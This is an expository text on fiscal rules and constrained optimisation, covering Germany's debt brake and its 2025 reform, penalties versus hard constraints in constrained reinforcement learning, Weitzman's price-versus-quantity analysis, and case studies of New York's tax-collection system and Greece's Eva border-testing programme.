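Germany wrote a stricter rule, the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit by majority vote in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, but must then adopt a repayment plan.

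This clause is poorly suited to a long-term increase in defence spending or to decades of postponed repairs, because neither is a temporary shock. In March 2025, parliament changed the constitution instead. Defence and certain other security spending now counts towards the limit only up to 1% of GDP, about €43 billion on a GDP of €4.3 trillion. A special fund can borrow another €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection over 12 years. The federal states together may run a deficit of 0.35% of GDP.

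The change to the debt brake required a two-thirds majority. The outgoing parliament passed it after the election, because the parties in favour would not have had two thirds of the seats in the new one. This returned the decision to people, although critics objected that voters had just elected a new parliament. The case also shows how much a hard constraint depends on the procedure for changing it. For years ordinary majorities could not change the debt brake, and its opponents could do so only by winning over enough of its supporters.

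### How much discretion to allow

Economists explain such rules as a compromise between commitment and flexibility. A government may know better than the public how much it needs to spend in a given year, but it may also give too much weight to spending now. Strict limits prevent overspending but leave the government unable to respond to a bad year.

Suppose the ideal deficit is 1%, 2% or 3% of GDP, with equal probability, and only the government knows which. The government always wants to run a deficit one point above the ideal, and the harm is the squared distance from the ideal. With full discretion, the average harm is 1. A fixed deficit of 2% reduces it to 0.67, and the best simple cap, 2.5%, reduces it to 0.5. Under that cap, the government runs a deficit of 2% when the ideal is 1%, and 2.5% otherwise.

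Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analysed this trade-off for a person who is tempted to overspend but may have good reasons to spend. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. For a government, the equivalent is a cap on the deficit, with freedom to choose any deficit below it.

A cap alone is not always the best rule. In the example, allowing only deficits of exactly 1% or 3.1% would reduce the harm to 0.41. A government that wants 2% in a calm year would choose 1%, because 3.1% is further from what it wants. Amador and colleagues identified when a simple threshold is best. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results. They showed that the best rule can include "money-burning", which discourages false claims by requiring whoever claims a high need to waste some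 resources. Few parliaments would approve such a requirement.

Shocks often last for years. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, found that the best fiscal rule then depends on the past. It loosens after a shock that calls for high spending and tightens again after one that does not. Such a rule is hard to keep because a later government would want to replace it.

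Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, assume that a government can always break a fiscal rule and that the penalty for doing so is limited. Under certain conditions on the shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any violation. Governments should sometimes break the limit and accept the penalty, but only if the available penalties are weak and the shocks that justify a violation are rare.

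The EU has done almost the opposite. Its procedure has many steps before a fine, and by the end of 2025 it had never fined a country for an excessive deficit. In 2016 it set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. A reason for this restraint, which the model leaves out, is that a large fine worsens the deficit of a country in crisis.

The theory supports escape clauses most clearly when outsiders can verify the emergency. Everybody could see the pandemic, so a clause tied to it gave governments little scope to exaggerate. The need for more defence spending is partly visible, but outsiders find it harder to judge whether a particular bridge or computer network is for defence.

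### Spending outside the limit

When a limit binds, its multiplier also measures the incentive to evade it. If another euro of borrowing would be worth €1.30 to a government, the government has a reason to move spending to an account the rule does not cover, as long as the move wastes less than 30 cents per euro.

One method is to call a subsidy an investment. If a government gives a state railway 5 billion to cover its losses, the deficit rises by 5 billion. If it records the same payment as a purchase of shares, the deficit may stay the same, although the government still has to borrow the money. Economists look for such transactions by comparing debt with deficits:

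$$\text{change in debt}=\text{deficit}+\text{stock-flow adjustment}$$

If a country reports deficits totalling 30 over ten years but its debt rises by 50, the adjustment is the remaining 20. Some of it may have a legitimate cause, such as a fall in the currency that raises the value of foreign debt. But in 2006 the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found that the EU's fiscal rules had led governments to use these adjustments to hide deficits, especially the part of the deficit caused by the business cycle. This fits the idea that governments evade a limit more when meeting it would do more harm, because cutting a deficit hurts most in a recession.

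In 2021, the German government had €60 billion of unused pandemic emergency borrowing authority. It moved this to a climate fund for use in later years, when the debt brake would again apply to ordinary spending. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023, partly because the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending related to the pandemic. The decision left a budget shortfall and contributed to the collapse of the governing coalition a year later.

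The 2025 reform creates a new boundary of the same kind. The government could pay for planned road repairs from the special fund and spend the money this frees in the core budget on something else. The law therefore requires ordinary investment to stay at or above 10% of the core budget. If ordinary investment would otherwise have been 12%, the government can still move the extra 2 percentage points into the fund.

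A learned policy could exploit such gaps without anyone intending it to. If its actions include loans to public companies and its constraint covers only the recorded deficit, an optimiser will favour loans whenever the deficit limit carries a high penalty. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, high earners exploited a similar gap in the tax schedule by alternating years of high and low income. The programmer can close the loan gap by limiting total debt, including guarantees and the debts of public companies, and by checking in every test run whether debt rises by more than the recorded deficits.

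## Penalties compared with constraints

A government could penalise borrowing instead of limiting it, by subtracting an amount from the optimiser's objective for every euro borrowed and accepting whatever level of debt results. Many economic simulations do this because any standard learning algorithm can handle a penalty. The two approaches sometimes lead to the same policy, but often lead to different ones.

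### Two ways to write one requirement

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost. The constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

and the version with a fixed weight $w$ on the cost is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)$$

The limit $d$ does not appear in the second problem. The programmer chooses $w$ before training and keeps it fixed, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts it until the policy meets the limit.

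Suppose a programme that spends $x$ brings a benefit of $40\sqrt{x}$, and its budget is 100. Each extra unit of spending adds about $20/\sqrt{x}$, which is 2 when spending is 100, so the multiplier on the budget constraint is 2. If a penalty of $w$ per unit spent replaces the constraint, the optimiser also stops at 100 when $w=2$, because further spending adds less benefit than penalty. It spends 123 when $w=1.8$ and 83 when $w=2.2$. Setting the weight 10% too low therefore causes a 23% overspend, while setting it 10% too high leaves 17% of the budget unused.

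Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the two problems agree in this way whenever the problem is convex and the weight equals the multiplier. In this example, convexity means each additional unit of spending brings no more benefit than the one before. The programmer still has to find the multiplier, usually by solving the constrained problem or training repeatedly with different weights.

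### When no weight gives the right answer

Ramirez and colleagues also give a small problem in which every fixed penalty weight fails. The task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at most $\epsilon$. As $x$ rises, $\cos x$ falls from 1 to 0 and $\sin x$ rises from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the answer is $x=\pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is 0.5 and $\cos x$ is 0.866.

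With a fixed weight $c$, the task is to minimise $\cos x+c\sin x$.

| Weight $c$ | Score at $x=0$ | Score at $x=\pi/6$ | Score at $x=\pi/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.116 | 0.5 |
| 0.577 (the multiplier) | 1 | 1.155 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.616 | 1.5 |

The correct answer never has the lowest score, even when the weight equals the multiplier. The optimiser returns $\pi/2$ when the weight is below 1, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and 0 when the weight is above 1, which uses none of the allowance.

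A public programme can have the same shape if its returns increase with its size. Suppose spending $x$ on a broadband network brings a benefit of $x^2$, because each new connection makes the others more useful, and the full network costs 10. If spending is limited to 5, the best plan is to spend all 5, for a benefit of 25. If the optimiser instead incurs a penalty of $w$ for each unit of spending, it builds the full network when $w$ is below 10 and nothing when $w$ is above 10.

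Such a problem can still be hard to solve when the limit is stated as a constraint. On the cosine problem, the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier, much as Stooke and colleagues did, and then found the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

### The right price with the wrong policy

CMDPs avoid part of this problem because they limit averages and allow lotteries. If a coin toss decides between the full broadband network and none, average spending is 5 and the average benefit is 50, twice that of the half-built network. With a multiplier of 10, the full network, no network and the coin toss all score zero. Lotteries cover the spending levels that a fixed weight would otherwise skip, so in a standard CMDP the right multiplier always gives the right *value*.

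A penalty may still not lead the optimiser to the right policy. With the penalty set at 10, the coin toss scores no higher than building the full network for certain, which costs twice the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious this can be with a monitoring task, restated here for a labour inspector. The inspector spends each day at head office, in the northern district or in the southern district. After a day at head office, the inspector must go to one of the districts. After a day in a district, the inspector can stay there or return to head office. The agency wants the inspector to spend at least a third of all days in each district and as many of the remaining days as possible at head office.

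One good policy is to toss a coin every day to choose between the two permitted moves, which leads to spending a third of the days in each place. Suppose a programmer removes the two minimums and gives a reward of 1 for each day at head office and a fixed reward for each day in a district.

| Reward for a day in a district | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 for both | Return to head office at once | Half the days at head office, so at least one district gets a quarter or less |
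| Above 1 for one district, and higher than for the other | Stay in that district | No visits to the other district |
| Exactly 1 for both | Any policy | Possibly no visits to one of the districts |

The correct multipliers are exactly 1, and they give the correct optimal value. But with these multipliers every policy earns the same score, so the learner can't use the score to choose between policies. The engine replacement lottery had the same property.

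Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training and letting the policy observe them. If the inspector neglects the north, the north's multiplier rises until the policy sends the inspector there. They prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run averages meet every minimum with probability 1, and that the reward comes close to the best possible if the updates are small. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of an agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps.

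In effect, the agency replaces the lottery with a running tally. A tally is easier to explain, since officials can tell a district that it got no visit this week because the other district was further behind. But the guarantee covers only the long run, so a district can still get too few visits in a given month.

### Charging only for violations

A penalty can also apply only to the part of the cost above the limit:

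$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-w\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

This keeps the limit in the problem and makes $w$ much easier to choose. In the programme with a benefit of $40\sqrt{x}$ and a budget of 100, the two kinds of penalty lead to the following spending.

| $w$ | Weight on all spending | Penalty on spending above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 178 | 178 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 44 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 100 |

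A penalty on violations is called exact if some finite penalty weight gives the same solution as the constraint. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved that their penalty for CMDPs is exact. According to Belouadah and colleagues, the weight must be at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. The programmer therefore needs only a safe overestimate of that multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues exempt exact penalties from their criticism.

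A penalty rate above the multiplier also removes the indifference. If the penalty is 12 for each unit of *average* broadband spending above 5, the coin toss scores 50, while building the full network for certain scores 100 − 12 × 5 = 40. If the penalty applies to each run separately, the coin toss incurs it whenever it selects the full network, which exceeds the limit. The half-built network then becomes the best choice once the penalty rate exceeds 15.

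The penalty must increase linearly above the limit. A squared penalty is almost zero for a small violation, so the optimiser's solution always exceeds the limit slightly. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared overspend leads to spending of nearly 110, and a penalty ten times as large still leads to about 101.

A very large penalty coefficient causes problems when the learner has to estimate spending from a few runs. Suppose a policy spends 99 on average, within the budget of 100, but a small sample gives an estimate of 102. With a coefficient of 1,000, the penalty is 2,000, five times the programme's benefit, and the learner will make sharp, unnecessary spending cuts. Belouadah and colleagues warn that large coefficients amplify estimation errors in this way.

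Belouadah and colleagues also tested two other penalty methods on nine robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The first used a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. Its average cost was above the limit on eight tasks, compared with four for the standard Lagrangian method. The second adjusted its penalty with a separate neural network. Its average cost was well below the limit on the five movement tasks, at 11 to 19, but it earned less reward than the researchers' own method on four of them.

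A government can also deliberately set the price too low to prevent every violation, as in Sun's trade-off rule for Medicaid.

### Experiments with fixed weights

Achiam and colleagues compared their constrained method with fixed penalty weights on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was penalized whenever it left a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, it ran the circle and left the safe zone far too often. With a weight of 5, it stayed in the zone but never learned to earn any reward. The only other weight they tried was 50, so a value between 1 and 5 might have worked. Their constrained method found a suitable trade-off without a search over weights.

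Ramirez and colleagues ran a more systematic test with a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes. They required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%, which conflicts with accuracy because each class contained half of the 400 points. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the Lagrangian method.

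| Method | Setting | Average probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0 to 1 (14 values) | 50–54% | Over 99% |
| Fixed weight | 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| Fixed weight | 4.6 to 100 (5 values) | 89–99.5% | About 50% |
| Lagrangian | 15 of the 20 step sizes | 70% | 84% |

With the five smallest step sizes, the multiplier rose too slowly to reach the target before training ended. With larger step sizes, it settled at about 1.83, between the weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that works. In practice, though, a wide range of step sizes worked, while the weight had to be nearly exact.

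Searching for a penalty weight takes time. In another test, they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. They needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of the target. At about 8 minutes each, these runs took nearly an hour, whereas a Lagrangian run took only 1.6% longer than one run with a fixed penalty weight. Overshooting did little damage here, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

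None of these are economic tasks, so they show how sensitive the methods can be to a coefficient, but not how often this happens with taxes or benefits. A long search for weights would be much slower with an economic simulation that takes days to train.

### Weights in a study of European debt

Khundadze and Semmler (2025), in *European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning*, use fixed weights for a problem that EU law states as limits. Their model divides the euro area into a North and a South. A single learner sets the interest rate and each region's budget balance, and tries to minimise

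$$\lambda_\pi(\text{inflation gap})^2+\lambda_y(\text{output gap})^2+\lambda_l(\text{debt gap})^2+\lambda_i(\text{interest gap})^2$$

added up over time. Each gap is the distance from a target. The debt gap is the distance between the two regions' average debt and 60% of GDP.

This penalty differs from the treaty's reference value in several ways. If the South owes 90% and the North 30%, the average is 60% and the penalty is zero, although the South is far above the reference value. Average debt of 50% incurs the same penalty as 70%, even though the treaty sets no lower limit on debt. Because the gap is squared, reducing average debt from 121% to 120% improves the score 121 times as much as reducing it from 61% to 60%.

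Khundadze and Semmler's objective does not include the 3% deficit limit. They report that budgets complied with the EU's rules by the end of their main simulation, but the objective did not require this. They give the objective's four weights only as symbols, so readers cannot tell how much output the learner would give up to reduce debt by one point.

In the main simulation, where interest rates are below the growth rate, the South's debt fell to slightly above 60% and the North's fell below 60%. When interest rates exceeded the growth rate, the South's debt reached 125% within 30 steps and the North's passed 150%. This result alone does not show whether the budget balances available to the learner were too small to stop the rise, whether the weights favoured other goals over stopping it, or whether the learner failed to find a good policy. With an explicit debt limit, the researchers could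 at least have checked whether any available policy met it.

### One hundred climate policies

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) avoids committing to a single set of weights for its two objectives, low global temperature and high economic output. In its climate model, JUSTICE, each of 12 world regions chooses how much to cut emissions and how much to save in every year from 2015 to 2300.

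They trained the regions' policies with 100 different pairs of weights and discarded every policy that another one matched or beat on both objectives. This left 22 policies, which they plotted as a frontier of temperature against output. On this frontier, a policy near the one with the least warming produced much more output with only slightly higher temperatures, so they chose it as their "climate policy".

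A government that uses such a frontier can look at the outcomes before setting a limit. For example, it can choose the policy with the highest output among those that stay below a given temperature, without having to know what a weight of 0.3 means. The disadvantage is having to train many policies when one constrained run might be enough.

Varying the weight on a penalty can also leave gaps in the frontier. Suppose the only three policies lead to warming of 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, with output of 80, 84 and 100. If each degree of warming carries a penalty of $w$ units of output, the middle policy beats the coolest only if $w$ is at most 4, and it beats the warmest only if $w$ is at least 16. No weight selects the middle policy, although a limit of 3°C would. A coin toss between the other two would average 3°C and an output of 90, but actual warming would be either 2°C or 4°C. Because JUSTICE relies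 on such weights, its 100 runs may miss some efficient policies.

Neither objective in JUSTICE measures equity, so the distribution across regions is a by-product. Emissions were more equal between regions under a compromise policy than under policies that put climate or output first. Equal emissions are a rough measure of fairness, since regions differ in wealth and in how much warming harms them. Biswas and colleagues say that fair policy design would need separate equity objectives.

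### When a price is better than a limit

There are arguments for penalties besides convenience. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a government that doesn't know what it costs firms to reduce pollution should set a price for pollution or fix the quantity. With a price, firms cut pollution less if cutting it turns out to be expensive, whereas with a fixed quantity they cut it by the same amount whatever the cost.

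Let $C''$ be how fast the cost of the last ton cut rises as firms cut more, and $B''$ how fast its benefit changes, which is negative if the benefit falls. The government sets its policy before it learns how far the cost of each ton differs from its forecast, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference. Weitzman found that the average advantage of a price over a quantity is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2\,(B''+C'')}{2\,(C'')^2}$$

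Suppose $C''=2$ and each ton turns out to cost 1 more than the government expected. Firms that face a price will then cut half a ton less than planned. The ideal response is to cut $1/(C''-B'')$ tons less.

| $B''$ | Ideal change in the cut | Change under a price | Change under a limit | Advantage of the price ($\sigma^2=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.33 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| −4 | −0.17 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

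A price comes closer to the ideal than a limit when the benefit of the last ton hardly changes, but a limit comes closer when that benefit changes quickly. One year's carbon dioxide emissions are close to the first case, because they add little to the total already in the air. The agency that must provide a hearing after freezing an account is an extreme example of the second, because each freeze beyond the tribunal's capacity denies somebody a hearing.

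An average limit in a CMDP works much like a price, because a policy that can observe costs will cut less in years when cuts are expensive and more when they are cheap, as long as the average meets the limit. Only a limit that holds in every run fixes the quantity in Weitzman's sense. The average limit differs from a fixed price when the government has misjudged the average cost, then corrects the simulator and retrains the policy. The average cut stays the same under the average limit but changes under the fixed price.

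Weitzman's formula assumes that the government knows both slopes and can measure every harm on the same scale as the costs. This assumption is reasonable for many pollutants, but much less so for a legal right.

### A cap with a price ceiling

A government can also combine a constraint with a penalty. In a carbon market with a price ceiling, it issues a fixed number of permits and sells more to anyone who pays the ceiling price. Suppose there are permits for 100 tons and the ceiling is 50 a ton. If the last ton cut to reach 100 costs firms 40 to avoid, emissions stay at 100. If it would cost 70, and that cost falls by 2 with each additional ton emitted, firms buy 10 extra permits and emissions rise to 110.

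This is the same formula as a penalty on violations, with $d=100$ and $w=50$. The cap holds while its multiplier is below the price ceiling, and above that the ceiling sets the price. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a well-designed mixture of permits and charges does at least as well as either alone, since each is a special case of the mixture. California's carbon market has had a price ceiling since 2021.

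The ceiling also helps with a learned policy because it gives the penalty a meaning. A parliament can debate whether avoiding a ton of carbon is worth more than 50, but would have less to say about a coefficient chosen because it made training go well.

### Accountability and rigidity

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability. This objection would apply even if the right weight were easy to find. A constraint states a level that people can check and contest, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. With a fixed weight, a programmer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. In the paper's classification test, lowering the weight from 2.15 to 1 reduces the average probability from 75% to 54%. An official who learned only that the programmers had roughly halved the weight would not know that the system now missed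 its 70% minimum.

This argument is strongest against coefficients that have no meaning outside the program. A carbon tax is a price too, but it is public, so everybody can see when a government lowers it. A government can also hide that it has relaxed a limit, for example by moving spending to accounts that a deficit limit does not cover.

Hard limits also have drawbacks. Sun's safety margin for Medicaid, for example, meant forgoing some health gains. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better for a preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose too sharp a cutoff. Many economic aims are like this. For example, few governments could explain why a Gini index of 0.30 is acceptable and 0.31 is not.

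A policy can meet a constraint when evaluated on its training data but break it in use. A penalty offers no better protection, but with a constraint an auditor can at least compare the results with a stated limit.

Publishing more of the results would partly answer both objections. An agency that uses a penalty can report the level its policy reached, and one that uses a limit can report the multiplier, so that others can judge how much the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly. But if a statute already sets the level, as with a spending cap, an agency that substitutes a penalty has changed the requirement, and publishing the coefficient does not give it the authority to make that change.

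## Two government systems: tax debts in New York and border tests in Greece

In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using constrained reinforcement learning to decide how to pursue unpaid taxes. In the summer of 2020, Greece used a learning system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva allocated a public health service, so it was not economic policy in the narrow sense. But Greece had a fixed number of tests a day, much as a tax department has a fixed number of staff hours, and both governments built these limits into their systems.

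### Tax collection in New York

The department collects over \$1 billion a year in overdue taxes. Its two main enforcement tools are the warrant, which gives the state a claim on a debtor's assets, and the levy, which orders a bank or another third party to hand over the debtor's money. Under state law, the department must have a warrant before it can issue a levy, garnish wages or seize other assets.

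*Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes how the state's tax department collected debts before 2009. Every debtor assigned to the call centre went through the same sequence of a phone call, a warrant, and then a levy or garnishment. Business debts above a certain amount went to field agents, although many could have been settled with a phone call, which costs far less than a visit. Other cases stayed in the call centre for so long that the business had often closed by the time a field agent received the file.

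The department began talks with IBM in 2005. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville et al., 2010) reports that the state spent about \$4 million on the project and that IBM had put about \$5 million into the underlying research.

### Legal rules and staff hours

Staff wrote about 300 legal and business rules. A program checks each case against them and marks every action as allowed or not, which gives the action mask described earlier. One rule forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has a completed warrant. Another forbids sending a collection letter to an invalid address, and a third forbids writing to somebody who has an active promise to pay within 30 days.

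The program enforces all these rules equally, but only the legislature can drop the warrant requirement, while a manager could presumably change the rule about letters. A catalogue like this should therefore record where each rule comes from. The published rules cover only the steps of collection, so if the department had miscalculated a debt, as Australia did under Robodebt, a levy could satisfy them and still take money that nobody owed.

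The system also limits the total number of actions. Abe and colleagues list the staff time each action takes and the maximum number per day.

| Action | Staff hours | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Order to deduct money from income | 0.01 | 10 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |

The system can also move a case to another office or take no action. Each office has its own supply of hours. The call centre has 225 hours a day, or about 30 people working seven and a half hours each. If they only phoned debtors, at 0.14 hours per call, they could make about 1,607 calls a day. That is below the cap of 2,000, so the hours bind first and the cap has a shadow price of zero. The cap would bind only if the centre had more than 280 hours a day.

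The department reaches the cap on orders to deduct money from income before it reaches the limit on hours, because ten of these orders take only a tenth of an hour. Miller and colleagues explain that some caps reflect how many actions of a given type the department considers reasonable.

Actions also use the same limited hours, so the system tends to select those that bring in the most money per hour, as in the earlier ranking by benefit per unit of cost.

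### How the system learned

About 200 features describe each case, including the size of the debt, past bankruptcies, payments in the previous year and the number of bank accounts or other sources the state could collect from. Abe and colleagues trained the system on roughly a million records, which covered a few hundred thousand taxpayers at five to ten past dates each.

So many features produce far too many possible states for the exact linear program described earlier. The algorithm instead sorts debtors into segments whose members respond similarly to each action, and works in rounds:

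1. Estimate from past records how much money each action brings in for each segment.
2. Use a linear program to allocate actions to segments within the limits.
3. Estimate each action's value again, as the money it brings in immediately plus the value of the case afterwards, assuming that later actions follow the allocation from step 2.
4. Form new segments from the new estimates and return to step 2.

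If $R(x,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in segment $x$, $M(x,a)$ the number of times the system takes it, $C(x,a)$ the hours it needs, $B$ the hours available and $n_x$ the number of debtors in the segment, step 2 solves

$$\max_{M\ge 0}\;\sum_{x,a}R(x,a)\,M(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x,a}C(x,a)\,M(x,a)\le B,\qquad \sum_a M(x,a)=n_x\ \text{ for every } x$$

In the deployed version, each office has its own limit on hours. The program also subdivides the segments so that everyone in a subgroup belongs to the same office and has the same permitted actions.

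Step 3 lets the system account for the value of a warrant, which may bring in nothing by itself. Suppose a levy on a debtor with a warrant brings in \$1,000 one step later, and the discount factor is 0.95. The warrant is worth \$950 if the department has time to follow it with a levy. If the department has enough hours for only half of these levies, the warrant's value falls to \$475. A phone call that brings in \$600 is then the better choice, but a learner that ignored the limit on hours would choose the warrant.

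Abe and colleagues tested this point on two other sets of records, one from a charity's mailings and one from the retailer Saks Fifth Avenue, with limits they added themselves. On both, their method did better in later rounds than one that ignored the limits while learning and applied them only when it allocated actions. On the charity data, the final difference was about 4% of what the charity's past policy had earned. This is modest, but it supports the argument for including constraints in training.

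The New York model departs from the standard CMDP in two ways. Its limits on staff hours apply every day rather than on average over time, which suits an office that cannot use next month's hours today. The model also assumes that collection actions barely change the overall mix of debtors. This is reasonable over a few weeks but weaker over several years, because a policy that issues fewer warrants leaves fewer debtors who qualify for a levy. Ignoring a similar change misled the planner in the earlier example of households in arrears.

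### Segments and individual debtors

The published segments give some idea of what the system learned. One segment covers debtors who had no warrant yet, had paid little tax the year before and had at least one source of money that the state could reach. The system allocated 5,103 warrants in this segment and took no action in 152 cases. A levy needs a source of money, so Abe and colleagues take this as a sign that the system was accounting for later steps.

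In another segment, the system moved 201 cases to a district office and took no action on the other 1,424. The linear program determines only how many cases receive each action, and Abe and colleagues' formula turns those numbers into probabilities. If all 1,625 debtors had the same permitted actions and the same office, each would have a 12% chance of being moved, which is the kind of lottery that a binding limit produces in theory.

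Before launch, the designers could test the policy only on records of the department's past actions, so they reweighted those records, much as Ramachandiran and colleagues did with Lyft's. If officials used to phone half of a segment and the new policy would phone 80%, each phoned case counts 1.6 times and each of the others 0.4 times. By this measure, the new policy collected considerably more than the old one. However, the probabilities of the department's past actions were themselves estimates, and, as at Lyft, the method cannot correct for influences that were not recorded.

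### Results in New York

Miller and colleagues compared 2010, the system's first full year, with 2009.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Revenue from overdue taxes | Up \$83 million (8%) |
| Warrants issued | Down 9% |
| Revenue per warrant | Up 22% |
| Levies served | Down 3% |
| Revenue per levy | Up 11% |
| Revenue from field offices | Up \$32 million (12%) |
| Average age of a case on reaching a field office | Down 9.3% |

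Revenue per warrant can rise even if total revenue does not. If a department issues 100 warrants and then drops nine that would have brought in nothing, revenue per warrant rises by about 10%. The reported rise was 22%, with 9% fewer warrants, so total revenue from warrants would have risen by about 11%. The same calculation gives a rise of about 8% for levies. Unless something else raised revenue from both, better targeting must account for part of the increase.

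The system's effect on revenue is hard to measure because the department had no control group to show what revenue would have been without it.

| Growth in revenue without the system | Gain due to the system |
|---|---|
| 0% | \$83 million |
| 2% | \$63 million |
| 4% | \$43 million |
| 6% | \$22 million |

Miller and colleagues put the system's gain at \$40–50 million, measured against the usual revenue growth of 2–4% a year. But revenue had grown by 6% in 2009, partly because New York had begun requiring banks to check their account holders against its list of debtors. If revenue would have kept growing at 6% without the system, the system added only about \$22 million.

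Miller and colleagues argue that 2010 should have been a weak year. They expected the effect of the bank checks to fade, the call centre was short of staff until October, and the economy was only beginning to recover. The department had forecast growth of 3%, almost all of it from the new system, which implies almost no growth without it. These are good reasons to think the gain was more than \$22 million. But according to INFORMS (2011), a professional society for operations research, the governor had asked the division to collect more to reduce the state's deficit, so managers had a reason to increase collections with or without the software.

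The evaluators also had an interest in the result. They worked for the department, IBM and a university, and the project was a finalist for an INFORMS prize. The department could have run a better test by handling a random tenth of its cases under the old rules for a year as a control group. The system could already run two models side by side until one proved superior. The projected gain of \$120–150 million over three years is the first year's estimate multiplied by three.

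### Was the new system fairer?

Miller and colleagues list fairness among the new system's benefits. They call the old sequence unfair because it treated a first-time debtor with a long record of paying on time like someone who had needed enforcement before. The new system takes each debtor's history into account. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011), a short follow-up to the paper of the same title, reports that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced a warrant or levy and calls this "a win for all".

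The designers describe no constraint on how enforcement was distributed across income or other groups. The reward was the money collected, though it could also include other measures of compliance. They print only four of about 300 rules, so others may have protected particular debtors. But from what they report, any gain in fairness was a by-product of better targeting.

The total number of warrants can fall while one group receives more. Suppose a department issues 100 warrants to low earners and 100 to high earners, and a new policy changes these numbers to 110 and 72. The total falls by 9%, as it did in New York, but warrants against low earners rise by 10%.

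The published segments give a reason to check whether the system was harder on the poor. The debtors who received warrants had paid less than a certain amount of tax the year before, while those in a segment that mostly received letters had paid more than a certain amount. Abe and colleagues suggest that the people who got letters would probably pay without further pressure. But people may also have paid little tax because they earned little. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not establish that the poor were treated more harshly. The department could have found out by comparing enforcement rates by income, and it could have limited any difference by adding one constraint to the linear program.

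### Limits on testing in Greece

Greece reopened its borders to tourists on 1 July 2020 and ran Eva from 6 August to 30 October. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that about 41,830 households a day registered to travel in August and September. Greece carried out about 5,400 tests a day, enough for 16.7% of the people who arrived.

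The Greek government could not quickly expand its testing capacity. Neither the EU nor the Greek scientific committee had approved rapid tests, and new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive. The government instead hired capacity at 32 public and private laboratories. Each could serve only nearby entry points because samples had to arrive twice a day. The planners used at most 80% of each laboratory's capacity so that a busy day would not delay results.

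This gave each of the 40 entry points its own daily budget. If $n_{k,e}$ is the number of travellers of type $k$ tested at entry point $e$, $b_e$ the number of tests available there and $A_{k,e}$ the number of arrivals, then

$$\sum_k n_{k,e}\le b_e,\qquad n_{k,e}\le A_{k,e}$$

Eva assigned tests one at a time and stopped when an entry point had none left, so no day's plan could exceed the budget.

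Separate budgets can reduce the number of infections found, because one more test may find more infections at one entry point than at another, just as the extra visit did more in one district than the other in the earlier example. Greece could not easily move tests between entry points because it had fixed its arrangements with the laboratories for the summer.

### Limits on personal data

EU data protection law requires authorities to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. All travellers to Greece had to complete a form at least 24 hours before arrival. According to Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the form collected name, age, gender, contact details, country of residence and countries visited in the previous 14 days, but no health information. Under the form's privacy policy, the data would be destroyed after 23 days.

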